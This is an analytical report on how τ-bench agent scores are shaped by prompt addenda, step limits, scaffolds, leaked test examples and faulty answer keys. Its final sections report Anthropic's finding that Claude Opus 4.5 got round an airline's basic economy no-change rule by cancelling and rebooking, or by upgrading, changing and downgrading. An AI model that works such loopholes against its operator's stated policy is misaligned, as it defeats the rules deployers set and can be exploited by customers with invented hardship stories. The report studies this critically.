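Anthropic's examples use placeholder details, such as a flight called ABC123, and explain the airline's rules without giving the answer to a particular task. By contrast, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page reports that the project withdrew all results from its "Few Shot" agent in December 2025 because the file of sample conversations in the agent's prompt contained examples from the test set. The project treated this as data leakage and now uses only the plain tool-calling agent for the leaderboard. Anthropic's text is more specific than general advice but less specific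 to the test than that agent's prompt.

Anthropic tested the general lines and the airline examples only together, so the ablation can't show how much each contributed to the 18 points. It also has no run that combines the airline text with extended thinking, or that uses the text without the tool. Either could have scored close to 58.4%. If the examples produced most of the gain, the "planning" tool that the launch appendix emphasizes mattered less than they did.

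Evidence from Princeton HAL suggests that what a prompt says affects scores more than how it is phrased. Its page *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* rates how well agents keep their accuracy when someone rewords the prompts, and eight of the listed agents have ratings between 0.84 and 1.00. If 0.84 means that an agent kept 84% of its accuracy, the worst affected of the eight lost about a sixth of its score. Anthropic's addendum raised Claude's score by more than two fifths, so it seems to have given the agent something that the policy alone did not.

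### From Claude 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic changed its addenda across three of its launches in 2025, and its descriptions became more candid about their purpose.

| Launch | Text added to the agent policy | Text added for the simulated customer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Airline: make better use of the planning tool | None mentioned | Example in a later engineering post |
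| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Airline and retail: make better use of reasoning | None mentioned | Not in the launch post |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Airline and telecom: avoid known failures | Telecom: end the conversation correctly | Not in the launch post |

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic added text to the retail prompt as well as the airline prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed no extra text for retail. The new text encouraged the models to write down their thoughts separately from extended thinking mode, and Anthropic said it was meant to help them use their reasoning abilities during extended thinking with tool use. The description of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet addendum sounded just as general, but the example that Anthropic later published included baggage fees. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether the Claude 4 text also contained airline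 and retail rules.

In a note at the top of the engineering post, Anthropic now recommends extended thinking over a separate "think" tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved and provides similar benefits. The note doesn't cover the optimized prompt, which had made a bigger difference than the tool.

The methodology section for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the first of the three to describe the purpose of the added text directly. According to Anthropic, the addenda to the airline and telecom policies instructed Claude to "better target its known failure modes when using the vanilla prompt", meaning Sierra's unaltered version. Anthropic must therefore have run the vanilla prompt and studied what went wrong, but it reports only the score with the addenda, which Dataconomy (2025) gives as 98.0% in telecom.

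Anthropic gave more detail about SWE-bench Verified in the same section of the launch post. It quoted the two sentences it had added to the prompt, one of which told the model to use tools "ideally more than 100 times", and said the score was an average over 10 trials. For τ²-bench, it gave neither the wording of its prompt addition nor the number of trials.

Anthropic also changed the simulated customer's prompt in telecom to prevent failures caused by the customer ending the interaction incorrectly. For example, if the customer signs off after the second of four repair steps, the phone stays broken and the agent fails the task even if it made no mistakes. The τ²-bench researchers found task-blocking simulator errors at a rate of 6% in telecom. At that rate, even a perfect agent would average about 94%, four points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 98.0%. The 6% rate comes from a small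 sample, but it suggests that 98.0% would be difficult to reach without a more reliable simulated customer.

Depending on its wording, the new text may have done more than repair the fault. An instruction to stay until the agent has finished would make the customer behave as the script intends. An instruction to stay until the phone works would go much further, because an agent that had given wrong advice could keep trying until it ran out of steps. Anthropic's description fits either instruction. Because the customer's instructions can affect the score, a later Claude model's telecom score can be compared with the 98.0% only if Anthropic used the same text for both the customer and the agent.

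### OpenAI's unmodified prompts

In April 2025, by contrast, a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* stated that its τ-bench scores were averages over five runs "without any custom tools or prompting". GPT‑4.1 scored 49.4% on airline tasks and 68.0% on retail tasks. Two days after that launch, OpenAI (2025) repeated the statement for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

This makes OpenAI's scores easier to interpret. The agent had only Sierra's policy, so the scores measure how well the model handles rules that nobody has adapted for it. They may also understate what the model can do. In the same post, OpenAI reported early testers' comments that GPT-4.1 can take instructions more literally, and recommended explicit and specific prompts. An airline that deployed the model would presumably follow that advice, but OpenAI did not follow it when running the benchmark.

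OpenAI changed the simulated customer by replacing the model that played it, not by adding text. It had found that the customer was especially prone to mistakes on the retail tasks. GPT-4.1's retail score rose from 68.0% to 73.6% when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as the customer. OpenAI published both scores, so readers can see how much the change mattered. Anthropic's customer addendum for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar purpose, but the launch post gives only the score with the addendum, 98.0%.

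The two developers' different practices affect which model ranks higher on the airline tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's launch score, which it got with the added text, is 9.0 points above GPT-4.1's, but its score without that text is 9.0 points below. Neither gap is exact, because the simulators and step limits may also have differed.

The same is true of Anthropic's claim at launch, before GPT-4.1 existed. In retail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's baseline score was already higher than that of OpenAI's o1. In airline, o1 scored 54.2% according to launch coverage. Without the optimized prompt, Claude scored at most 41.2% there, even with the "think" tool or extended thinking, so it needed that prompt to be state of the art. OpenAI later listed o1 at 50.0% in airline, still well above Claude's scores without the optimized prompt.

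### A policy rewrite by an outsider

Developers have an interest in the scores they publish, so even a small test by someone else is useful. In September 2025, Przemysław Hejman ran one for the company Quesma to find out whether a cheaper model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, would do better on the telecom tasks with a clearer policy (Hejman 2025, *Tau² Benchmark*).

He asked Claude to rewrite the telecom policy documents so that a smaller model could follow them more easily. Claude turned long explanations into numbered steps and decision trees, replaced ambiguous conditions with yes-or-no questions, and named the exact tool for each action. It also added a list of mistakes that AI agents commonly make and instructions to retest the phone after every repair. These changes went further than Anthropic's addenda because they replaced Sierra's wording instead of adding to it.

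| GPT-5-mini, 20 telecom tasks, two trials each | Original policy | Rewritten policy |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| pass^2 | 40% | 50% |
| Tasks failed in both trials | 6 | 3 |

Hejman reports a 22% boost, which is the relative increase. In absolute terms, the score rose by 12.5 points, from 22 successful conversations out of 40 to 27. With so few conversations, the standard error of the difference is about nine points, so repeating the comparison could plausibly show no improvement or twice as much. GPT-5-mini also played the customer in both runs, and mistakes by a small model in that role would add to the noise.

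Hejman also compares the new score with those of larger models and notes that GPT-5-mini now does better than o3, which scored 58%. That comparison is weaker than the one between his own two runs, because he used only 20 of the benchmark's tasks, o3 worked from the original policy, and the simulated customer may have been different.

The experiment is still informative because Hejman may have obtained the new text without first reviewing failed conversations. He asked Claude to analyze the policy documents, and he doesn't mention looking at failures beforehand. If he didn't, a company could do the same sort of editing before its agent had spoken to a single customer, with less risk of fitting the text to particular test tasks. He later published both versions of the policies, so anyone can repeat the test with more trials or another model.

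Sierra's researchers also saw gains from their own, more detailed telecom policy, but these were smaller than Hejman's, which is another reason not to rely on his exact figure. A clearer policy probably helps in telecom, but the size of the gain is uncertain and may vary from model to model.

### Whether a tuned score is a fair one

The best defense of prompt addenda is that companies use them too. An airline whose service agent kept making the same mistake would change the agent's instructions. Anthropic advises customers to write examples suited to their business, including decision trees for common situations and ways to check that the agent has all the information it needs. By this reasoning, the 58.4% shows what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could achieve for an airline that followed this advice, and the 40.4% shows what it would achieve for one that did no work on its prompt.

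The default prompt is not neutral either. Sierra wrote the airline policy in 2024, when the strongest agent it tested was built on GPT-4o. A newer model that behaves differently may lose points because of the policy's wording rather than because it can't do the work. Running two developers' models on the same unaltered text may therefore still favor the one that better suits Sierra's style.

These are good reasons to publish a tuned score, but much weaker reasons to publish only that score. An airline writes its instructions after reading last month's conversations, then uses them with new customers. Anthropic wrote the Claude Sonnet 4.5 addenda after studying failures on the benchmark, and nothing in its launch post suggests that it set aside some tasks for the final score. If the addenda correct mistakes on the same tasks that produce the score, some of the gain will disappear on new tasks.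 We can't use the ablation to measure that loss, because all four of its airline configurations ran on the same 50 tasks.

A deployer also needs the text of the prompt addenda. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet example is public, and an airline could adapt it in an afternoon. For the 98.0% telecom score, Anthropic's launch post only describes the addenda. A phone company might do just as well with its own instructions, but it can't tell from the published score how much effort that would take.

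In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 post, Anthropic took OpenAI's results from OpenAI's own documents, so those models didn't run with Anthropic's addenda. This is normal practice, and writing a good addendum for a competitor's model would be a lot to ask. But the customer's prompt doesn't depend on the agent, so changing it would probably help a competitor's model as well. According to Hejman, GPT-5 scores about 97% in telecom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by around one point, or roughly one task in 114. If the new customer prompt turned just two in a hundred conversations from failures into successes, it would account for all of that lead.

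The case for giving an older model the same text is stronger, since a developer can do that itself. In a footnote to the engineering post, Anthropic reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved with the configuration used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but gives no figures. In the launch appendix, as reprinted by Notebookcheck, Anthropic says it reran the older model because the dataset had changed slightly, but doesn't specify whether that run included the airline addendum. If it didn't, part of the new model's improvement in the launch chart came from the prompt.

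In telecom, a developer could avoid much of this problem with little extra work. It could write the addendum after studying its model's failures on the 2,171 generated tasks that the benchmark leaves out, then run the benchmark's own 114 tasks once. Both sets combine the same underlying phone faults, so the score would still be higher than on a new kind of support problem. But it would at least show whether the addendum works on conversations its writers hadn't read.

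## Changes to step limits, thinking budgets and scaffolds

Besides changing the prompts, a developer can allow longer conversations, let the agent reason for longer, or replace the software that connects the model to the test. Any of these can raise a τ-bench score without a better model. The effect of longer conversations is the easiest to check, because a single count from the developer's records gives an upper limit on it.

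### How a "think" call uses up steps

τ-bench counts every completion by the agent's model as a step, so a call to the "think" tool uses as much of the limit as a database lookup or a message to the customer. Take an invented conversation of 18 steps, 13 of which are lookups or changes to the database. If the agent stops to think after each of those 13, the conversation grows to 31 steps, one more than the default limit of 30 allows.

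Extended thinking doesn't use extra steps. As Anthropic explains in its engineering post on the tool, the model does its extended thinking before it starts a response, so both are part of the same completion. An agent can write thousands of tokens (word fragments) of extended thinking in a single step.

An agent that runs out of steps gets no credit for work already done. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, explains that τ-bench calculates a result only when the simulated customer signs off or the agent transfers the customer to a human. An agent that has made the right booking by step 29 therefore still fails if it reaches the limit before the customer says goodbye.

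### The most that a higher limit can add

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic raised the step limit from 30 to 100 to leave room for the written thoughts that its prompt addendum encouraged. It said most conversations finished in under 30 steps and only one went past 50.

To see how much the higher limit could have mattered, let f be the share of conversations that ran past the old limit. Under the old limit all of them would have failed. Under the new one, at best, all of them pass. The other conversations end the same way in both cases, as long as the agent doesn't behave differently because of the limit. So:

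0 ≤ score with the new limit − score with the old limit ≤ f

Suppose a developer runs the 50 airline tasks five times each with a limit of 100 steps, and the agent passes 150 of the 250 conversations, a score of 60%. If 20 conversations (8%) ran past the old limit of 30 steps, the score under that limit would have been between 52% and 60%. If the developer also reports that 9 of those 20 passed, the reader can calculate that the agent would have passed 141 conversations under the old limit, or 56.4%, so the higher limit added 3.6 points.

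The limit can have a much larger effect on pass^k, because one failed trial makes every set of k trials that includes it fail. In the same example, suppose the 20 long conversations all passed, each came from a different task, and the agent also passed the other four trials of each of those tasks. With the old limit, each of those tasks would have four passes out of five, and its pass^4 estimate would fall from 1 to 1/5. The average over all 50 tasks would fall by 32 points for pass^4 and 8 points for pass^1. In general, a higher limit can add up to k times f to pass^k.

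For Claude 4, Anthropic would have to state the total number of conversations and how many ran past 30 steps. Its note says only that "most" finished in under 30, so the higher limit could have added nearly 50 points. The true effect is probably far smaller, but readers can't confirm that from the note. A limit of 50 would have given nearly the same score as a limit of 100, because only one conversation ran past 50 steps, and with five trials of each airline task, one conversation is worth 0.4 points.

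Anthropic's August 2025 launch post for its next model, *Claude Opus 4.1*, repeats the methodology paragraph word for word, including the single conversation above 50 steps. Anthropic may have reused the paragraph without updating the count, which is at least as likely as both models producing exactly one such conversation. If so, there is no public count of long conversations for Opus 4.1.

An average number of steps is a poor substitute for f. If conversations average 12 steps, it follows only that at most 39% of them ran past 30, since 12/31 is about 0.39. Averages are still useful for comparing models. *AgentCompass* (2026), a paper on shared software for testing agents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took considerably more steps than other models on software engineering tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 typically needed fewer. The same limit can therefore lower the score of one developer's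 model more than another's.

Outsiders can calculate f if a developer publishes full trajectories, but they need to check who performed each recorded action. Liu found that 68% of the 2,334 τ-bench airline records published by Princeton's HAL project also contained actions by the grading software, which replays the correct solution to obtain the goal state. Counting those actions as the agent's makes the conversations look longer than they were.

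Some developers routinely state the step limit. *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 100 steps per trial for τ²-bench telecom and names the model that played the customer, Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 without reasoning, so another tester can copy both settings. Results on the official leaderboard typically use GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the choice of simulator is another reason, besides the step limit, to be careful when comparing the result.

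Raising the step limit is one of the milder changes a developer can make, because few companies would end a customer's conversation after the agent's thirtieth step. The higher limit matters more when the developer also adds prompt text that makes conversations longer, because a 30-step limit might reduce the benefit of that text. Someone who copies only the prompt and keeps the default limit may therefore get a lower score.

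### Thinking budgets and effort settings

A thinking budget caps the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. Anthropic offered this setting to API customers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describing it as a way to trade speed and cost for answer quality. Customers can set the cap as high as the model's output limit of 128,000 tokens. The model often stops well before the cap, so two runs with the same budget can use very different amounts of computing.

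Claude Opus 4 launched at $75 per million output tokens, so a response that used the whole 64,000-token budget of the Claude 4 τ-bench runs would cost $4.80. Few customer-service replies would need nearly that much reasoning, but readers can't tell how much the agent used without token counts or the cost of the runs.

Other developers offer named levels such as "low", "medium" and "high" instead of a token count. Two models that both ran at "high" may have reasoned for very different lengths of time, because the levels have no common definition. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels mean. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the HAL project, reports that the software HAL used to call the models translated "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. That is less than a fifteenth of the budget in the Claude 4 launch post, so a HAL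 entry for Claude Opus 4 at "high" is not a repeat of Anthropic's test.

More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort gave an equal or lower score in 21 of them. Most of their results came from single runs, in which chance alone can reverse a small difference. If extra reasoning had no effect, we would expect about half of the comparisons to show no improvement, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence that it lowers scores and fairly good evidence that it doesn't reliably raise them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, extended thinking alone raised the airline score by 8 points and lowered the retail score by about one.

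### Choosing the best setting after the run

For the Claude 4 post, Anthropic chose the better of the results with and without extended thinking. This can inflate a score even if both settings are equally good, because each measured score depends partly on luck and the higher of two scores is usually the luckier one.

The size of the bias depends on how noisy the scores are. Judging by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results over repeated trials, a single run of the 50 airline tasks has a standard error of roughly five points, and an average of five runs has one of about 2.2. If two settings have the same true score and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the higher result will on average exceed the true score by the standard error divided by √π, or about 0.56 standard errors. With more settings to choose from, the expected excess grows:

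| Equally good settings tried | Excess from one run each | Excess from five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 6 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |

If one setting is much better than the others, it will nearly always score highest, and the bias almost disappears. The bias is largest when the settings perform about equally well, which is also when a reader learns least from knowing which one scored highest.

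A developer can avoid the bias by choosing the setting first and then running the benchmark again for the published score, or by publishing the score for every setting. Anthropic published τ-bench scores for the Claude 4 models only with extended thinking. It may never have run the models without it, in which case it didn't select between the two modes and this bias doesn't apply.

Reporting a model's best mode is reasonable in principle, because customers can also choose the best setting for their own work. But if a developer chooses the mode separately for each benchmark or domain, the launch table may describe a combination that no customer uses. If Anthropic had done this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the "think" tool, it would have reported the airline score with extended thinking and the retail score without it. An operator that used one setting for both airline and retail customers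 would get a lower score than reported in one of the two domains.

### What cost figures would add

Suppose one setting passes 60% of conversations at 20 cents each, and another passes 63% at $1 each. Over 100 conversations, the second setting costs $80 more and handles three more customers correctly, so each additional success costs about $27. Many companies would spend less by transferring those three customers to a person. A launch chart that shows only the pass rates would make the second setting look clearly better.

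HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists the total cost of each run next to its accuracy, which most launch posts don't do. The listed costs leave out the discounts that developers give for repeated prompt text, and Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice. In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, across several benchmarks, the recorded usage was exactly double the true amount, while 46 runs had no duplication. For Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort, the leaderboard gives $149.98 for the 50 airline tasks, or about $3 per conversation. Liu's corrected total is $74.99, or about $1.50 per conversation.

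Only some of the costs HAL lists are doubled, so an agent can look twice as expensive as another that cost the same. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a notice in October 2026, but had not recalculated the costs by early November.

### What a custom scaffold changes

A scaffold determines what the model can see and do at each step. It can put the whole policy in the system prompt or make the agent open a file to read it, and it can keep the full conversation or shorten it. It also determines what happens after an error. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that reached a developer's request limit and failed without retrying, so the test software recorded a wrong answer even though the model never had a chance to respond.

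Using one scaffold for every model makes a comparison more consistent, but the scaffold may still favor some models. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A developer could therefore favor its own model through its choice of scaffold alone.

A scaffold can determine whether τ-bench grades a conversation. HAL ran the airline tasks with a plain tool-calling scaffold and with its own general-purpose agent, which sends the customer a closing message and then stops. The simulated customer could sign off in reply but usually doesn't. Without a sign-off or an earlier transfer to a human, the conversation never formally ends, and τ-bench records it as a failure without checking the database. Liu found that τ-bench graded only 51% of this agent's conversations,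 compared with 98% for the tool-calling scaffold.

Liu then graded the remaining conversations from the existing logs. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose agent's average score rose from 30% to 43%. Across the nine models that HAL ran with both scaffolds, the general-purpose agent had trailed the other scaffold by 13 points and now tied with it. Much of the gain came from tasks where the database should end unchanged, so those passes are weak evidence of skill. But the score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change to the database, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed conversations on those tasks.

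This weakens only one piece of the evidence for specialized scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues also found that task-specific scaffolds beat the general-purpose agent in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

### A scaffold that contained test tasks

HAL's worst problem with a τ-bench scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository. Kapoor and colleagues originally ran their airline evaluations with the repository's "few-shot" agent, whose file of sample conversations turned out to include tasks from the test itself.

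The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on these runs when they found the leak using Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for particular kinds of behavior. The final scores alone did not reveal the problem. The researchers excluded the few-shot results from the paper's analysis, and the HAL project removed them from the public leaderboard on 8 December 2025.

It isn't clear how much the leak raised the scores. Liu's audit includes both the withdrawn few-shot scores and the tool-calling scaffold's scores for nine models on the same 41 database tasks. The few-shot scores are higher for five models and lower for four, ranging from 22 points higher for GPT-4.1 to 16 points lower for DeepSeek V3, and are about two points higher on average. The scaffolds differ in other ways and each score comes from only one or two runs, so these differences don't measure the leak's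 effect. But they vary too much for anyone to correct the withdrawn scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

A developer could have used this agent in good faith and truthfully described it as the benchmark's own. Naming an official scaffold in a footnote is useful, but readers would also want to know which version of the code the developer ran and whether anyone had compared the examples with the test tasks.

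### The same choices on SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Anthropic's Claude 4 post shows how much a scaffold can raise scores by making several attempts at each task. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with one attempt per problem and two simple tools. The scores rose to 79.4% and 80.2% in a "high compute" version, in which the models made several attempts in parallel, and Anthropic discarded those that broke visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This is a legitimate way to solve problems, since the selection didn't use the hidden tests that decide the score, but a customer would need a comparable scoring model and would have to pay for the extra attempts. Anthropic's scores are also hard to compare with OpenAI's, because OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solved 72% of those 477 could score anywhere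 from 68.7% to 73.3% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. Parallel attempts would be harder to use on τ-bench, because an agent can't hold several conversations with the same customer and keep only the best.

The effect of a scaffold was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, or scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the provider adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores come from different effort settings, but the gap was still 35.9 points when both harnesses used maximum effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the "none"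 setting. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. The adapter shows what a customer can get by using OpenAI's own features, while the standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With both models on that harness, Astra's lead is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. Sol would probably have done better with the adapter's features, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described a threefold gain from them in July 2026.

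## Faulty tasks, policy loopholes and dropped domains

Developers can also change the test itself, by correcting tasks or by leaving a whole domain out of the results. They have good reasons to do either with the airline domain, because reviewers have found faults in nearly half of its 50 tasks. But both changes usually raise the reported score, so readers need to know what the faults were and how much fixing them changed the scores.

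### How a wrong answer key distorts a score

In airline and retail, where the annotated goal state serves as the answer key, a mistake in the key can make an agent that follows the policy fail the task on every trial. If a set of N tasks contains m tasks like this, the highest score such an agent can reach is

1 − m/N

so each of these keys lowers the airline ceiling by two points.

A wrong answer key can also reward a mistake. In one airline task, a customer whose flight was late doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation. The original key includes a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent has to break the policy to pass.

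Princeton HAL describes four kinds of fault on the page for its reduced airline set. The first three examples below come from Cuadron and colleagues, and the last is invented for illustration.

| Fault | Example | Effect on a careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected value | The customer wants tickets for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, but the key has Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | Always fails |
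| Key contradicts the policy | The key includes the $150 certificate | Always fails, while a careless agent can pass |
| Ambiguous request | The customer says to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one | Passes by luck |
| Impossible date | On 15 May, the customer asks to move to a flight on 10 May | Can't do what the customer wants |

Ambiguous requests lower reliability scores the most. An agent that picks one of the two cards at random passes half of its trials, but it passes four in a row only one time in sixteen, so its pass^4 on that task is about 6%. The agent looks erratic even though either card was a reasonable choice.

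### An agent that does nothing scores 38%

Faults can also raise scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). Sierra's GPT-4o agent scored 35%. The empty responses can pass because the right answer to many of the tasks is to change nothing.

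Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, the principle that an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. They drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. τ-bench is not unusual, since seven of the ten had problems with task validity and seven had problems with grading.

Some older scores are lower than the 38% that an agent gets by never replying. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton HAL's list for all 50 airline tasks score below it, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's baseline run, at 33.2%. Those agents would still be more useful to an airline than a silent one. They lost points by making mistakes while trying to help, which a silent agent can't do.

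An agent that does nothing also passes some tasks because their answer keys are wrong. In four of the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the original goal state was an unchanged database, although the reviewers concluded that the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight. But correcting the keys doesn't solve the problem. The right outcome in the corrected certificate task is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing now passes that task too.

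### Who reviewed the tasks

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon published the most thorough review. They checked every retail and airline task by hand, corrected the keys, added detail to the customers' instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They also noted that the same faults remained in the retail and airline domains of τ²-bench.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 |
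| Tasks with a corrected key | 24 | 18 |
| Instructions that lacked detail | 31 | 53 |
| Estimated ceiling on scores | about 70% | about 92% |
| Tasks out of reach at that ceiling | about 15 | about 9 |

The last row, which follows from the estimated ceilings, is smaller than the number of corrected keys, partly because some faults make an agent fail only some of its trials and partly because a few corrections can't have changed any result. In one airline task, for example, the reviewers deleted two flight searches and a calculation from the key. These don't alter the database, so an agent that skipped them would have passed anyway.

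At least one correction is debatable. In that task, a customer says that someone has already approved his cancellation by phone. Under the original answer key, the agent should leave the booking alone, but the corrected key has the agent look up the reservation and cancel it. An airline might well want its agent to be more skeptical, since any customer could make that claim.

The figure of 24 faulty airline tasks appears in several places, but it comes from this one review. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) excluded the 24 tasks on the review's list and tested 15 models on the other 26. Princeton HAL uses the same 26 tasks for its main reliability results.

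The 26 remaining tasks have fewer faults than the original 50, but some are probably still faulty. Cuadron and colleagues judged the instructions for 31 airline tasks too vague, and Princeton removed only 24 tasks. At least seven of the remaining 26 must therefore have had vague instructions, unless the project also adopted the reworded versions. The smaller set also means that a comparison between two agents depends on fewer cases, with each task worth 3.8 points instead of two.

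Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a new version of the airline domain, in which Anthropic fixed the set-up and grading of multiple tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it changed, but it submitted the fixes to Sierra, so outsiders can inspect them.

### What the corrections did to scores

There are published scores for six models on both the original airline tasks and a corrected set. The two testers used different corrections, prompts and simulators, so the table is useful for comparing models only when the same tester ran them.

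| Model | Tester | Original airline | Corrected airline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |
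| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |

Every model scored higher on the corrected tasks, but the gains varied too much to correct an old airline score by adding a fixed number of points. The ranking also changed. GPT-5 rose from last of three models on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. In Anthropic's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by seven points on the original tasks but trailed it by half a point on the corrected set.

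Chance explains some of this movement. Cuadron and colleagues averaged three runs, which leaves a standard error of roughly three points on each score. GPT-5 went from 6.0 points behind Claude Sonnet 4 to 6.8 points ahead. That 12.8-point swing is a little over twice its standard error, so the change of order is probably real. The corrected scores correspond to whole numbers of passes in 147 conversations rather than 150, which suggests that one task was missing from those runs.

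Better keys explain only part of the rise. The reviewers also gave the customers more detailed instructions, which left the agents less to guess and may have made the conversations easier as well as fairer. Cuadron and colleagues report only the combined effect, and separating the two would take an experiment that changed only the keys. In retail, where they changed a smaller share of the keys, the three models gained 2.6, 4.3 and 9.0 points.

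Faulty tasks can also mislead someone who is testing an improvement to an agent. SABER, which gives the Amazon paper its name, is a scaffold that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before the agent changes the database. With it, GPT-5's score rose by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but only 3.1 points on the corrected ones. Cuadron and colleagues write that the gains were consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but in airline that is true only of the other two models. Perhaps the request for confirmation settled questions that the vague instructions had left open, such as which card to charge. If so, much of GPT-5's gain on the original tasks came from working around their faults.

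Rabanser and colleagues found that faulty tasks also make agents look overconfident, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. They ran each task five times and asked the agents to rate their confidence at the end. On the 26 remaining tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, and the agents' confidence matched their results much better. But the agents didn't become reliably more consistent from one run to the next, so faulty tasks are not the main reason agents pass a task once and fail it the next time.

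### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy rule

The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so when a customer asks for one, the correct response in the answer key is a refusal. Anthropic observed Claude Opus 4.5 finding two ways to give these customers what they wanted without breaking the wording of the policy.

The first was to cancel the reservation and book a new one for the dates the customer wanted. The model's reasoning treated this as two permitted operations rather than a modification.

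The second loophole used the rules on cabin classes. Basic economy passengers can pay to move to a higher class, and passengers in higher classes can change their flights. The model upgraded the ticket, then changed the flights. In some versions of the plan, it would then move the customer back to basic economy.

τ-bench marked these conversations as failures because the database had changed and the key said it shouldn't. This kind of grading can't distinguish an agent that ignored the rule from one that read it closely and found a gap.

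Anthropic says the behavior appeared without any instruction to look for loopholes and persisted across several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Sympathy seems to have contributed. When a simulated customer needed to move a flight after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning before looking for a way to help.

Anthropic then tried a clearer policy. When the text said that the airline wanted to prevent any route to a modification, not only direct changes, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic gives no scores for this check and doesn't say how many conversations it involved, so the size of the effect on the airline score isn't public. The new text stated the purpose of the rule, and companies that do the same may not need to think of every workaround in advance.

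### Good service or a breach of the policy

The best argument that this was good service comes from the benchmark's own tasks. In Sierra's sample task about mia_li_2017, a customer who was still allowed to cancel, the correct solution is to cancel and rebook, as in the first loophole.

In the Amazon review, Cuadron and colleagues list policy rules for two other airline tasks. These include cancelling and rebooking when a basic economy ticket can't be modified, and upgrading it to economy before changing the flights. Both original keys already required changes to the customer's bookings, and the reviewers objected that the keys accepted too few ways of making them. The benchmark therefore seems to have rewarded in some tasks what it penalized in others.

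However, basic economy is cheap because the customer gives up the right to change plans. If an agent upgrades a ticket, moves the flight and then downgrades the ticket again, the customer ends up with a basic economy booking on different dates, which is what the rule forbids. If an airline's agent did this routinely, the rule would have little effect. Anthropic also acknowledges a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and it refers readers to its tests for reward hacking.

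Sympathy makes this more serious for a company, because a customer can invent a bereavement. An agent that looks harder for exceptions when it hears a sad story will treat both honest and dishonest customers differently from how the company intended.

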